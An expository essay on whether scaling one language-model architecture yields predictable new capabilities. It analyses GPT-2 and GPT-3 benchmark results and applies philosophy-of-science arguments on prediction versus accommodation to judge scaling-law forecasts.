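# Scaling-law predictions and whether scaling one architecture yields the new capabilities predicted

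## The claim and the terms needed to state it

The scaling hypothesis is the view that a neural network gains more, and more varied, abilities when its builders make it larger and train it on more data, without redesigning it. The debate mostly concerns language models, which are programs that predict text, and especially OpenAI's GPT models. Part of the support comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error in predicting text to its size, the amount of training text, or the computation used in training. Few people deny that larger models have turned out more capable, but people disagree about whether anyone predicted this or whether the prediction was read into the results afterwards.

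*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, which correctly answered 4.1% of the trivia questions it was given from a collection called Natural Questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested GPT-3, a model of nearly the same design with 175 billion adjustable numbers, on questions from the same collection, and it answered 29.9% correctly.

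In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern wrote that with GPT-3 the benefits of scale had continued as OpenAI forecast. But Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did. A footnote from December 2020 adds that no one was on record as having successfully predicted the specific capabilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3. These statements are consistent because they concern different claims, and distinguishing those claims requires some terms.

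### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given a run of tokens, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

A program produces text by picking a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text so far and running the model again. A user's question serves as the beginning of a text, called the prompt, which the model continues.

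A neural network's architecture is how its layers are built and connected, regardless of its size or training data. The GPT models use the transformer, a 2017 architecture made of a stack of layers with the same structure. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. The adjustable numbers that control these steps are called parameters, and a model's size usually means its number of parameters.

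Training begins with random parameters. The training program runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. This first and longest phase is called pretraining. Post-training covers everything later, such as fine-tuning on instructions, or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that succeed. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 models in the trivia test had only pretraining.

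Loss is the average error in predicting the next token of text that was left out of training. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Many papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, held back about 660 million of their 23 billion tokens to measure loss.

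Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by this estimate its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the share that the model gets right. The score also depends on what the prompt contains. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples. The model gets no further training on the task in either case. GPT-3 scored 29.9% on Natural Questions in a few-shot test and 14.6% in a zero-shot test. Radford and colleagues described their whole method for GPT-2 as zero-shot, but its 4.1% also came with example questions and answers in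 the prompt, so GPT-3's few-shot score is the fairer comparison.

### What stays fixed and what varies

Scaling one architecture, in the strict sense, means keeping the type of layer, the connections between layers and the training task the same while changing the number of layers, their width, the amount of data and the compute. For a standard transformer, Kaplan and colleagues give the parameter count, excluding the table that converts tokens to numbers, as about 12 × layers × width². The formula gives 1.47 billion for GPT-2, which has 48 layers of width 1,600, and 174 billion for GPT-3, which has 96 layers of width 12,288. The ratio of layers to width has little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers, so the parameter count alone can describe a model's size.

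GPT-2 and GPT-3 differ in more than size. Unlike GPT-2, GPT-3 has some attention steps that draw on only part of the preceding text, and it can take in twice as many tokens at once. The difference in training data is a bigger problem for the trivia example. Radford and colleagues removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training text, while Brown and colleagues included it, and GPT-3 went through it about three times during training. Natural Questions relies heavily on details found in Wikipedia, so some of the rise from 4.1% to 29.9% may come from the choice of text, and those two figures don't isolate the effect of size. The GPT-3 work allows a cleaner comparison because Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Trivia scores rose smoothly with size across those models too.

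The meaning of "scaling" has also changed. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) traces how, after GPT-3, the focus of scaling shifted from parameters to compute, then to data and its quality, and finally to reinforcement learning, longer chains of written reasoning, and computation at the time of use. Success with any of these shows that increasing something helps, but not that enlarging one architecture without other changes would have produced the same results.

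### Four claims that share a name

"Scaling works" may mean that loss falls predictably as one architecture is scaled. This claim, the loss claim, is the most precise of the four because it concerns one quantity that anyone can measure and a formula can predict.

The score claim is that scores on known tasks rise predictably with scale. It can fail while the loss claim holds, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and a given task depends on only a small part of it. Gwern compares a model that picks "he" or "she" at random with one that always matches the pronoun to the name, and estimates that their losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. That difference would hardly show on a loss curve, but on a pronoun test the second model would be perfect and the first would score at chance. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues,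 2022) makes a comparison to weather, where the average for a season is easier to forecast than any one day. A score may also stay flat when loss improves. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on knowledge-intensive tasks did not improve with scale as procedural skills did. But trivia scores rose smoothly with scale in the GPT-3 series, which suggests that this cannot be true of knowledge tests in general.

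The new-ability claim is that one can predict which new abilities will appear and at what scale. Someone who had seen only the smaller GPT-3 models' trivia scores could have extrapolated them to make a decent guess about the largest model's score. But they could not have predicted from those scores how well it would do three-digit addition, which models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got right less than 1% of the time and the largest got right 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues add that an ability may stay unknown, even in a finished model, until somebody happens to supply an input that calls for it, and without a test for the ability there are no scores to extrapolate.

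Many sceptics of scaling doubt this claim but do not dispute the loss claim. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *So far, bigger and bigger language models have proven more and more capable*, accept that loss has fallen with striking regularity but hold that users care about new abilities, whose arrival follows no known law. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* argues instead that scaling mostly "de-noises" capabilities that small models already show. If that is right, there are fewer new abilities to predict than enthusiasts suppose, and much of what looks new is an existing skill that has become reliable.

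The generality claim is that scale widens the range of tasks a model can do, including tasks nobody trained it for. If a forecaster had correctly predicted the model size at which three-digit addition would appear, that would support the new-ability claim. It would show very little about generality, since a model can learn arithmetic and remain poor at much else. GPT-3 still struggled with ANLI, a benchmark that tests whether one sentence follows from another.

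The generality claim can also be true where the new-ability claim is false. Models might grow steadily broader while nobody can predict which abilities they will gain next. Gwern's two statements are therefore consistent. Gwern credits OpenAI with forecasting that the benefits of scale would continue, but could not find a forecast that listed specific abilities and the model size at which each would appear.

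### The argument in premises

The case for expecting more general abilities from a larger model of the same design runs as follows.

1. Loss falls as the model, its data and its training compute grow.
2. To reach a lower loss, a model must acquire the skills that the text demonstrates.
3. Users can call on those skills in tasks for which the model had no specific training.
4. None of this requires a change of architecture.

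From these it is supposed to follow that enlarging one architecture yields steadily more general abilities.

Premise 1 requires less than the loss claim because loss only has to fall, not follow a curve predicted in advance. But it must fall far enough for interesting skills to appear. Kaplan and colleagues note that loss must eventually level off, because natural language contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, so the premise depends on whether those skills appear at a loss above that minimum. The relevant evidence is a series of training runs at many sizes, with a curve fitted to the small runs and checked against the large ones.

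The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Gwern calls the reasoning behind it the pretraining thesis and illustrates it with rough figures for loss in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and the space occur lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to between 3 and 4. Learning associations between words brings it below 3, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. People reach about 0.7. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, the errors that remain are of a different kind, such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or treating a character as alive ten sentences after their death. According to the thesis, a model needs something that functions as reasoning to remove those errors.

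Gwern admits to never having found this argument convincing on its own, with good reason. The premise is hard to deny at the limit of perfect prediction. Short of that limit, a model can lower its average loss in many ways, and it might keep absorbing facts and turns of phrase without ever acquiring the rarer skills. It might also need more text than exists to acquire them. Relevant evidence comes from comparing loss with scores on many tasks, and from comparing models that reach the same loss by different routes. If models with equal loss had equal abilities regardless of size or design, the premise would be much stronger. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, adopt this as a working assumption for models with the same pretraining data, but add that these abilities are often hard to know in advance. Loss might therefore determine what a model can do without helping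 anyone forecast it.

Premise 3 depends on a user being able to state a task in the same medium as the text. A system that does many tasks must condition its output on the task as well as on the input, and a prompt such as "translate to French", followed by an English sentence, supplies both. It is unclear how new the task is to the model. Brown and colleagues deliberately leave open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one from its training data. If it only recognises tasks, it can do only those found in its training text, and the claim of generality must be narrowed. Tests on newly invented tasks provide evidence on this question, as do searches for test questions in the training data.

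The fourth premise had a serious alternative in 2020. According to Gwern, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, believed that general intelligence would require finding the right algorithms one at a time and then scaling up each one. An experiment that changes only size can support the premise within the range of sizes it covers. The makers of later systems changed several things at once, so we have to estimate how much each change contributed to the gain.

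Even if all four premises are true, they do not specify how far loss must fall before a model can add, or whether it will learn to add before it learns to translate. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) argues that an experiment could refute the claim that error falls with compute along a power law, a curve of fixed mathematical form. It argues that no experiment could refute the claim that new abilities unexpectedly emerge as error falls, because that claim does not specify which abilities will emerge or when. A believer can therefore say that the argument implied almost any new ability, and that almost any missing one is missing because the model was still too small.

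## What separates a prediction from a later interpretation

Philosophers of science have long debated whether a success that a theory's supporters claim only afterwards is worth less than a correct forecast. A theorist predicts a result if the theory implied it before the result played any part in building the theory. A theorist accommodates a result by building the theory to fit it after it is known. For example, researchers who fit the constants of a scaling law to losses they have already measured are accommodating those losses. Post hoc interpretation is looser, because the interpreter leaves the theory unchanged and claims, once the result is known, that the theory had implied it all along.

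In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly "predicts" that evidence. Most people would call this cheating. But she has misled others about the strength of her evidence only if a theory gains more support from predicting evidence than from being adjusted to fit it.

### Whether the order of theory and evidence matters

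William Whewell, a nineteenth-century Cambridge polymath, held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes should impress only the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to Karl Popper, who thought a theory scientific only if some observation could refute it, and to Imre Lakatos, who judged whole research programmes. Each programme is a series of theories with a fixed core and outer assumptions that researchers revise when facts contradict them. It progresses if the revised theories predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. In a talk that LSE has put online, Lakatos gave the return of Halley's comet and the bending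 of light by gravity as examples.

Lakatos's standard allows researchers to revise a theory to fit a result it did not predict. When chemists discovered argon, it had no place in Mendeleev's periodic table, so they added a column for it. Douglas and Magnus point out that this would have looked like an attempt to rescue the table if the new column had not quickly led to correct predictions of neon and other gases. Researchers who revise a scaling law after a failed prediction can meet the same standard if the revised law then correctly predicts results for new models.

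The usual argument for prediction is an analogy with two archers. One hits a bull's-eye already painted on the side of a barn, while the other shoots first and paints the bull's-eye around the arrow. Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, thinks this argument fails as it stands because it confuses the theory with the theorist. The analogy is about the archer's skill, but the question is about the theory. If the data had been different, the theorist who accommodated them would have built another theory, but the theory actually proposed would still have been wrong.

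Data can also strongly support an accommodation, a hypothesis built to fit them. Mayo (2014) describes the suspect procedure as using data to construct a hypothesis and then using them "again" to support it. In one of her examples, someone averages a class's test scores and concludes that the class mean is that number. The hypothesis came from the scores, but they support it about as well as any data could, because a false value would not have fitted them.

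John Worrall's account separates such cases from the painted target. A theory usually has a core and some free parameters, numbers that the core leaves open. Evidence needed to set a free parameter supports the finished theory only if something else supports the core. For example, sodium light makes bright and dark fringes when it passes through two slits, and a physicist who assumes that light is a wave can calculate its wavelength from them. The fringes don't by themselves show that light is a wave. But once the wavelength is fixed, the theory implies a definite pattern for a one-slit experiment, and a match there supports the core too.

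The constants of a scaling law are free parameters in this sense. If the law has three constants and the researcher has three models, a close fit is almost guaranteed and is little evidence that the law has the right form. With thirty models the fit could have been poor, so a close fit is some evidence. Correctly predicting the loss of a far larger model that was not used in the fit is stronger evidence. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that the order in time matters, so on his view it is irrelevant whether the larger model was trained before or after the law was fitted.

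A thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests that a theory can be more credible if it was stated before the evidence was seen. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the apparently random sequence, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 outcomes in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both hold the same theory and the same evidence fits it, but most people would trust only the second person's prediction of the last toss. The chance of 99 lucky guesses is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so even a very improbable method of foreseeing coin tosses becomes a better explanation than luck. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The two people then seem about equally credible, because anyone can see how the sequence continues. Predicting a result in advance therefore adds credibility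 only when the result was hard to guess from what everyone already knew.

Lipton's own argument for prediction concerns fudging. A theorist who knows the right answer may add complications until the theory delivers it, perhaps without noticing. A forecaster doesn't know which complications to add, much as a doctor in a double-blind trial doesn't know which patients received the drug. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a statistical version. Measurements contain noise, and a curve with enough adjustable constants can pass through every point while predicting the next one badly, which is called overfitting. One guard against it is Akaike's criterion, which scores a family of curves by fit and simplicity together:

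score = log P(data | best-fitting curve) − number of adjustable constants

Hitchcock and Sober compare a scientist who fits a theory to part of the data and predicts the rest with one who fits a theory to all of it. If we can compute a score for each theory, knowing which scientist made the prediction adds nothing. If we cannot see the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, a successful prediction is a sign that the scientist who made it did not overfit.

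Eric Barnes, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, asks what reasons a scientist had for publicly endorsing a theory. A credible scientist who endorses a theory before the evidence arrives presumably has reasons, and if her prediction succeeds, that supports her reasons as well as the theory. But Barnes also notes that in a large enough group of people forecasting coin tosses, someone will have a long run of successes by luck, and that person deserves no more trust than a lottery winner.

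These defences treat successful prediction as a sign of some other merit, such as a reliable method or a simple theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, calls these views weak predictivism. Scientists are divided on whether prediction provides better evidence. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers. Among natural scientists, 54.7% rated correctly predicted new phenomena as better evidence than known phenomena that a theory explains. The same share of philosophers and 36.4% of social scientists agreed.

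Weak predictivism seems right, and it is enough to make it important when a claim about scaling was made. An outsider seldom knows how many formulas a laboratory tried before it published one, or how many commentators expected something else and kept quiet. Douglas and Magnus add that checking when somebody made a forecast is fairly easy, while checking whether a known result influenced a theory is much harder.

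However, the date of a prediction does not determine which other claims its success supports. Lange describes arbitrary conjunctions, such as "the sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number", in which evidence for one part does not support the other. According to Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, Worrall agrees that what matters in the coin example is whether confirmation spreads within a theory. "Scaling works" may be an arbitrary conjunction of a forecast about loss and a forecast about new abilities. If the forecast about loss is correct, that should raise our confidence in the forecast about abilities only to the extent that abilities depend on loss.

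### How much a forecast risks

Lipton notes that scientists can choose which predictions to check, and that they have a motive to choose those that would support the theory most. A cautious forecaster can use the same freedom to choose the safest. Bayes' rule shows what this costs:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader gives even odds to some claim about scaling, and a supporter of the claim forecasts that "abilities will improve". The probability of improvement is 0.95 if the claim is true but still 0.80 if it is false, because engineers also improve the data and the training methods. When abilities do improve, the odds rise by a factor of 0.95/0.80, about 1.19, and the reader's confidence in the claim rises from 50% to about 54%.

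Suppose the supporter had instead forecast a narrow range for the next model's score on a named benchmark. The probability of a score in that range is 0.50 if the claim is true, since even a true claim leaves room for error, and 0.05 if it is false. A score in the range multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 10, which raises the reader's probability from 50% to about 91%. Vague predictions would need 14 independent successes to raise it more than that, and improvements in successive years are hardly independent.

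A score outside the narrow range would lower the reader's confidence to about 34%. If abilities had failed to improve, it would have fallen further, to 20%. The larger drop doesn't make the vague forecast riskier, because that failure was improbable whether or not the claim was true. The supporter also never said what would count as improvement, so a year with no progress could be described as a year of slow progress. If the supporter would accept every outcome as a success, the probability of success is 1 whether the claim is true or false, and the reader stays at 50%.

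The answer depends heavily on the figure of 0.05, the probability of a hit if the claim is false. A narrow range is a risky prediction only if the best rival account makes it improbable. If people who reject the claim would have forecast the same range by drawing a straight line through the last few scores, that probability might be 0.40, and a hit would bring the reader's confidence in the claim only to about 56%.

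### How free choices manufacture confirmation

A person can also remove the risk of being wrong by choosing what to count after seeing the results. Mayo gives the example of a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some high correlations were likely to arise by chance, and an investigator could have searched for them afterwards and presented them as discoveries.

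Results from language models offer the same freedom. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model has taken 20 benchmarks. An analyst can mark each by 3 metrics, for instance by exact answers, by partial credit, or by the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The analyst can then plot the scores against 2 axes, parameters or training compute. That makes 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 readings. If each has an independent 5% chance of looking right by luck, we should expect about 6 lucky confirmations, and the chance of at least one is

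1 − 0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 99.8%

Real readings are correlated, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others and the three metrics are calculated from the same answers. But even if the 120 readings were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the chance would be 64%.

Searching many readings for a match undoes the advantage of a narrow range. If the claim were false, an analyst who searched all 120 readings would still find a score that "landed where scaling implied" 99.8% of the time. Such a report, even a sincere one, can therefore raise the odds that the claim is true by a factor of at most 1/0.998, so a reader who began at 50% stays at about 50%.

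Selection among forecasters has the same effect. If a thousand people each publish a forecast that has a 5% chance of coming true by luck, about fifty will be right, and people will later quote those fifty.

### Five tests for a prediction

The following tests estimate how much a success would be worth.

1. **A date before the result.** The forecaster must have recorded the statement before he or she could have known the outcome. For someone inside a laboratory, that means before the laboratory first measured it, which may be months before publication.
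2. **A stated quantity, scale and margin.** The statement gives the loss or score in question, the model size or training compute at which it applies, and the range that counts as a hit.
3. **A result that would count as failure.** "Models will reason once they are large enough" has none, because a supporter can always ask for a larger model. A good statement also covers awkward cases, such as test questions that leak into the training data.
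4. **A rival forecast to beat.** The rival may be a sceptic's stated expectation. If nobody has offered one, a straight line through earlier results will do.
5. **Every forecast reported, including the failures.** Readers need to know how many forecasts the author made, and preferably how many other people made on the same question.

A claim that fails all five may still be true, but its successes are poor evidence for it. Passing all five doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be right either. Bode's Law, a formula for the sizes of the planets' orbits, fitted the known planets and then gave correct distances for Uranus and the asteroid belt. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, was far from where the formula put it. Douglas and Magnus think the earlier successes were easy to dismiss as flukes because no known mechanism produced the pattern. A scaling law that rests on curve-fitting alone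 could fail in the same way at the next size up.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Recollection is the weakest evidence that a prediction came before the result. A researcher who remembers having expected a result may be right, and the memory may lead to a dated email or lecture. Without such a record, nobody can check what quantity the researcher had in mind or how confident they were. People who expected the opposite also have little reason to come forward.

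In a back-test, a researcher fits a formula to smaller or older models and checks it on larger or newer ones whose results already existed. This can show that the formula extrapolates, since the constants come from one set of models and the check from another. If the researcher publishes the whole procedure, including the formulas that failed, a back-test may be nearly as good as a forecast for judging the formula. But the researcher may have been influenced by the larger models' scores when making choices that aren't counted as constants, such as the shape of the curve, the benchmarks, and which models to leave out. A back-test from 2024 also cannot show that anybody foresaw a result from 2020, however well the formula fits.

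A dated forecast can show that. It also rules out the result having shaped the forecast, provided that the author could not have seen the result early. But it often leaves open how the forecast should be scored. If the forecaster did not specify the prompt or the benchmark version, someone must choose it afterwards, which brings back some of the freedom behind the 120 readings. A single dated forecast also doesn't show how many others its author made.

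In a pre-registered test, the forecaster publishes the forecast in advance, along with the model, benchmark, prompt, metric and pass mark, so the result can be interpreted in only one way. A correct forecast is strong evidence that the forecaster's method works for that quantity at that scale, but only a controlled comparison can establish why the score rose.

Dellsén's argument gives a reason to qualify this order. He holds that accommodated data are less likely to be fraudulent, because a scientist who had no hypothesis when collecting the data had no motive to distort them to fit it. A laboratory that publicly forecasts its own model's score and then runs the test itself does have such a motive, unlike a researcher who back-tests a formula on scores that other people published years earlier. A pre-registered test therefore deserves first place only if someone without a stake in the outcome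 measures the result or can repeat the measurement.

### Two statements compared

The statement "Larger language models will be more capable" can have a date, but it fails most other tests of a prediction. "Larger" could mean twice the size or a thousand times, and "capable" could include anything from trivia to arithmetic. If a larger model did worse on one benchmark, the author could point to another. Whether the statement beats a rival prediction depends on when somebody made it. In 2020 it had some value because DeepMind, by Gwern's account, was betting on new algorithms instead. It has much less value when most sceptics also expect larger models to score better.

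Here is an exact prediction, invented for comparison: "A model with the architecture and training data of model M, but ten times its parameters, will score between 60% and 66% on benchmark B in a few-shot test that an outside group runs before the end of 2027." If published with a date, it passes the first three tests, and a score of 59% or 67% would count against it. It doesn't include a rival forecast, so that has to come from elsewhere. If the model scores 63%, the prediction is impressive when a straight line through the scores of M and its smaller predecessors gives 50%, but it adds almost nothing when the line gives 62%. The test of full reporting requires a list of the author's other forecasts, so no single sentence can pass it.

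A correct forecast would support the score claim but would do little to support the new-ability claim, because the forecaster could extrapolate from smaller models' scores on B. To test the new-ability claim, the forecaster would have to name a task that every existing model fails and the size at which models will begin to succeed. Generality is even harder to state exactly, because the tasks should be ones that nobody prepared the model for. One way to test it would be to forecast, before training ends, what share of fifty tasks the model will pass, and have an outside group invent the tasks after training ends.

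## What the GPT-2 paper predicted and what it only reported

The GPT-2 paper came out in February 2019, more than a year before GPT-3. In it, Radford and colleagues give no score, size or date for any model larger than the four they had already trained. Most of their statements about scale are observations of those four models. They also conjecture about why a model should learn other tasks while learning to predict text. The clearest claim about larger models is in the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

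### The four models and their scores

Most language systems at the time learned a single task from labelled examples, which Radford and colleagues thought made them narrow and brittle. Training one system on many tasks was a promising remedy, but the two most ambitious attempts had combined only 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and training objective, and Radford and colleagues suspected that hundreds or thousands were needed. They turned to ordinary web text because it already contains unintended demonstrations of tasks. For example, an article that quotes someone in French and then gives the meaning in English demonstrates translation.

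OpenAI built its dataset, WebText, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links that earned at least three "karma" points from other users. This gave 45 million links and, after cleaning, about 8 million documents with 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI trained four transformers on WebText, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters, and named the largest GPT-2. A later OpenAI post gives the sizes as 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million, but the differences are too small to affect how the scores compare.

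The four models share a dataset and a design, so their scores show the effect of size fairly well. That effect is harder to isolate when comparing GPT-2 with the original GPT. OpenAI calls GPT-2 a direct scale-up of GPT, but it had more than ten times the data as well as ten times the parameters. Radford and colleagues also doubled the length of text the model could take in and rearranged some steps within each layer.

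GPT-2 did best on tests close to its training task. It beat the previous record on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without any training on them. One of these, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, chosen so that a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2 got 63.24% right, above the previous record of 59.23%. It reached that score with a filter that kept very common words out of its answers, since such words seldom end a sentence. Without the filter it scored 52.66%, below the record. Both scores are hard to compare with the record, because the model that set it could answer only with words from the passage. OpenAI's announcement gives the 63.24% without mentioning the filter.

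The results were weaker on tasks that people might want done for their own sake:

- **Reading comprehension.** CoQA is a set of conversations in which one person asks questions about a document. GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the expected answers that runs to 100. This matched or beat three of four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers, but people score 89. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often took shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.
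- **Translation.** From French to English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, also out of 100. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent.
- **Trivia.** The 4.1% on Natural Questions compares with 30 to 50% for systems that could look up documents. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right.
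- **Summaries.** To get a summary of a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" at the end and let the model continue. On an average of three measures of overlap with a reference summary, GPT-2 scored 21.40, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98.

Leaked test questions explain little of this. The researchers searched WebText for runs of eight words that also occur in the tests. Removing every LAMBADA passage that shared such a run lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

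Radford and colleagues call all these results "zero-shot", but the translation and trivia prompts contained worked examples, which for translation were pairs of English and French sentences. Brown and colleagues later conceded that the label was ambiguous. The CoQA prompts included the earlier turns of the conversation, which also show what an answer looks like. Only the summarization prompts had no demonstrations, and GPT-2's summaries barely beat random sentences. The demonstrations weaken the results as evidence for the generality claim, since a model that continues a visible pattern has had more help than one that works from an instruction.

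### How straight the line was

In the abstract, Radford and colleagues write that increasing a model's capacity improves performance "in a log-linear fashion across tasks". This means that multiplying a model's size by a given factor always adds the same number of points to its score. If a tenfold increase takes a score from 30% to 45%, the next tenfold increase should take it to 60%.

This claim describes models that already existed, so it is an observation, and readers can check part of it. It refers mainly to a graph of the four tasks listed above, and the text gives few of the smaller models' scores on those tasks. On trivia, for example, GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest model, which therefore scored about 0.8%, but two scores cannot show whether the trend is a straight line. The paper gives a score at every model size for LAMBADA and for the Children's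 Book Test, in which a model picks a missing word from ten choices.

| Parameters (millions) | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA points gained per tenfold increase in size | Children's Book Test, common nouns | Children's Book Test, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 45.99% | | 87.65% | 83.4% |
| 345 | 55.48% | 20.2 | 92.35% | 87.1% |
| 762 | 60.12% | 13.5 | 93.45% | 88.0% |
| 1,542 | 63.24% | 10.2 | 93.30% | 89.05% |

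The middle column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which size increased. From 117 to 345 million parameters, that factor is 2.95 and its logarithm is 0.47, so a gain of 9.49 points works out to about 20 points per tenfold increase in size. This figure would stay the same if the series were log-linear, but it falls by half. Extending a straight line through the two smallest models, with size on a log scale, gives about 68.6% for the largest, which is more than 5 points too high.

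The score for common nouns drops by 0.15 points at the largest size, which is probably noise. People score only 96% on this test, so there was little left to gain. On LAMBADA, where people score more than 95%, a model at 60% still has plenty of room to improve.

Unfinished training may explain some of the slowdown. Radford and colleagues report that all four models still "underfit" WebText and that their loss on held-out text was still improving with more training. If the larger models were further from finished when training stopped, models of that size could do better than their scores indicate. We can't tell from the published scores whether this was the case. The scores do show that performance generally rose with size, which is a weaker claim than the one in the abstract.

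Radford and colleagues also compare their results with earlier work on scaling. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, had taken datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and cut each into portions that roughly doubled in size. For each portion they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on separate test data. The error followed a power law:

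error = α × (amount of training data)^β

Here α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. In practice β was usually between −0.07 and −0.35. For German-to-English translation it was about −0.128, so ten times the data cut the error by roughly a quarter. Better architectures lowered α but left β unchanged.

Radford and colleagues wrote that their results, though much noisier, suggested that trends similar to those Hestness and colleagues found hold for individual tasks and continue past a billion parameters. This was a report rather than a forecast, because the model past a billion parameters was GPT-2 itself. The comparison is also loose, because Hestness and colleagues increased the data and let the model size follow, while Radford and colleagues held the data fixed and increased only the model.

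Under a power law, each tenfold increase in model size removes a constant share of the remaining error, so the gain in points shrinks each time rather than staying constant as in a log-linear trend. On LAMBADA, the error fell per tenfold increase in size by 34% between the two smallest models, then by 27% and 23% over the next two steps. A power law fits these numbers better than a log-linear trend does, though the gains shrink faster than a power law would allow. The two trends imply different scores for a larger model, so a reader who wanted to predict GPT-3's score would have had to choose between them.

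### Why predicting text might teach tasks

The conjecture about mechanism starts from an idealised case. Suppose the training text contains the instruction "translate to French", then an English sentence, then the same sentence in French. The model's loss on this stretch of text is a sum:

total loss = loss on the instruction and the English + loss on the French

Language-model training minimises the whole sum, while ordinary supervised training for translation would minimise only the last term. A model that gave every possible next token its true probability, given everything before it, would make both terms as low as they can be, because getting the probabilities right at one position doesn't prevent the model from getting them right at another. The best possible predictor of such text is therefore also the best possible translator of the kind the text demonstrates. The same holds for any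 other task in the text, which is what Radford and colleagues mean by saying that the two objectives share a global minimum.

The GPT-2 paper calls this a "slightly toy setting" and identifies the difficulty as whether training can reach the minimum in practice. Away from the minimum, a model could have a lower average loss than another and still be much worse at a rare task, because rare tasks count for very little in the average. For example, the researchers had removed non-English pages from WebText, and a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes, or one part in 4,000. If a model's loss on French rose by 5, which would ruin its French, its average loss would rise by only 0.00125. An improvement of 0.002 on everything else would more than make up for that.

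All four GPT-2 models underfit their data, so none reached the minimum of the training loss, where the argument holds. Web text also differs from the idealised case because writers rarely state an instruction and then carry it out, and what they write is sometimes wrong. A perfect predictor of WebText would reproduce these mistakes as often as they occur in the text.

The idea had some support from preliminary experiments, in which large enough language models learned several tasks from text in the idealised format, though much more slowly than with direct supervision. For ordinary text, Radford and colleagues call it their "speculation" that a model with enough capacity will begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated there, because this helps it predict the text.

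The word "will" makes the GPT-2 paper's conjecture sound like a forecast, but it does not specify how much capacity is enough. The researchers published the conjecture together with its test, so outsiders could not see what they had expected beforehand.

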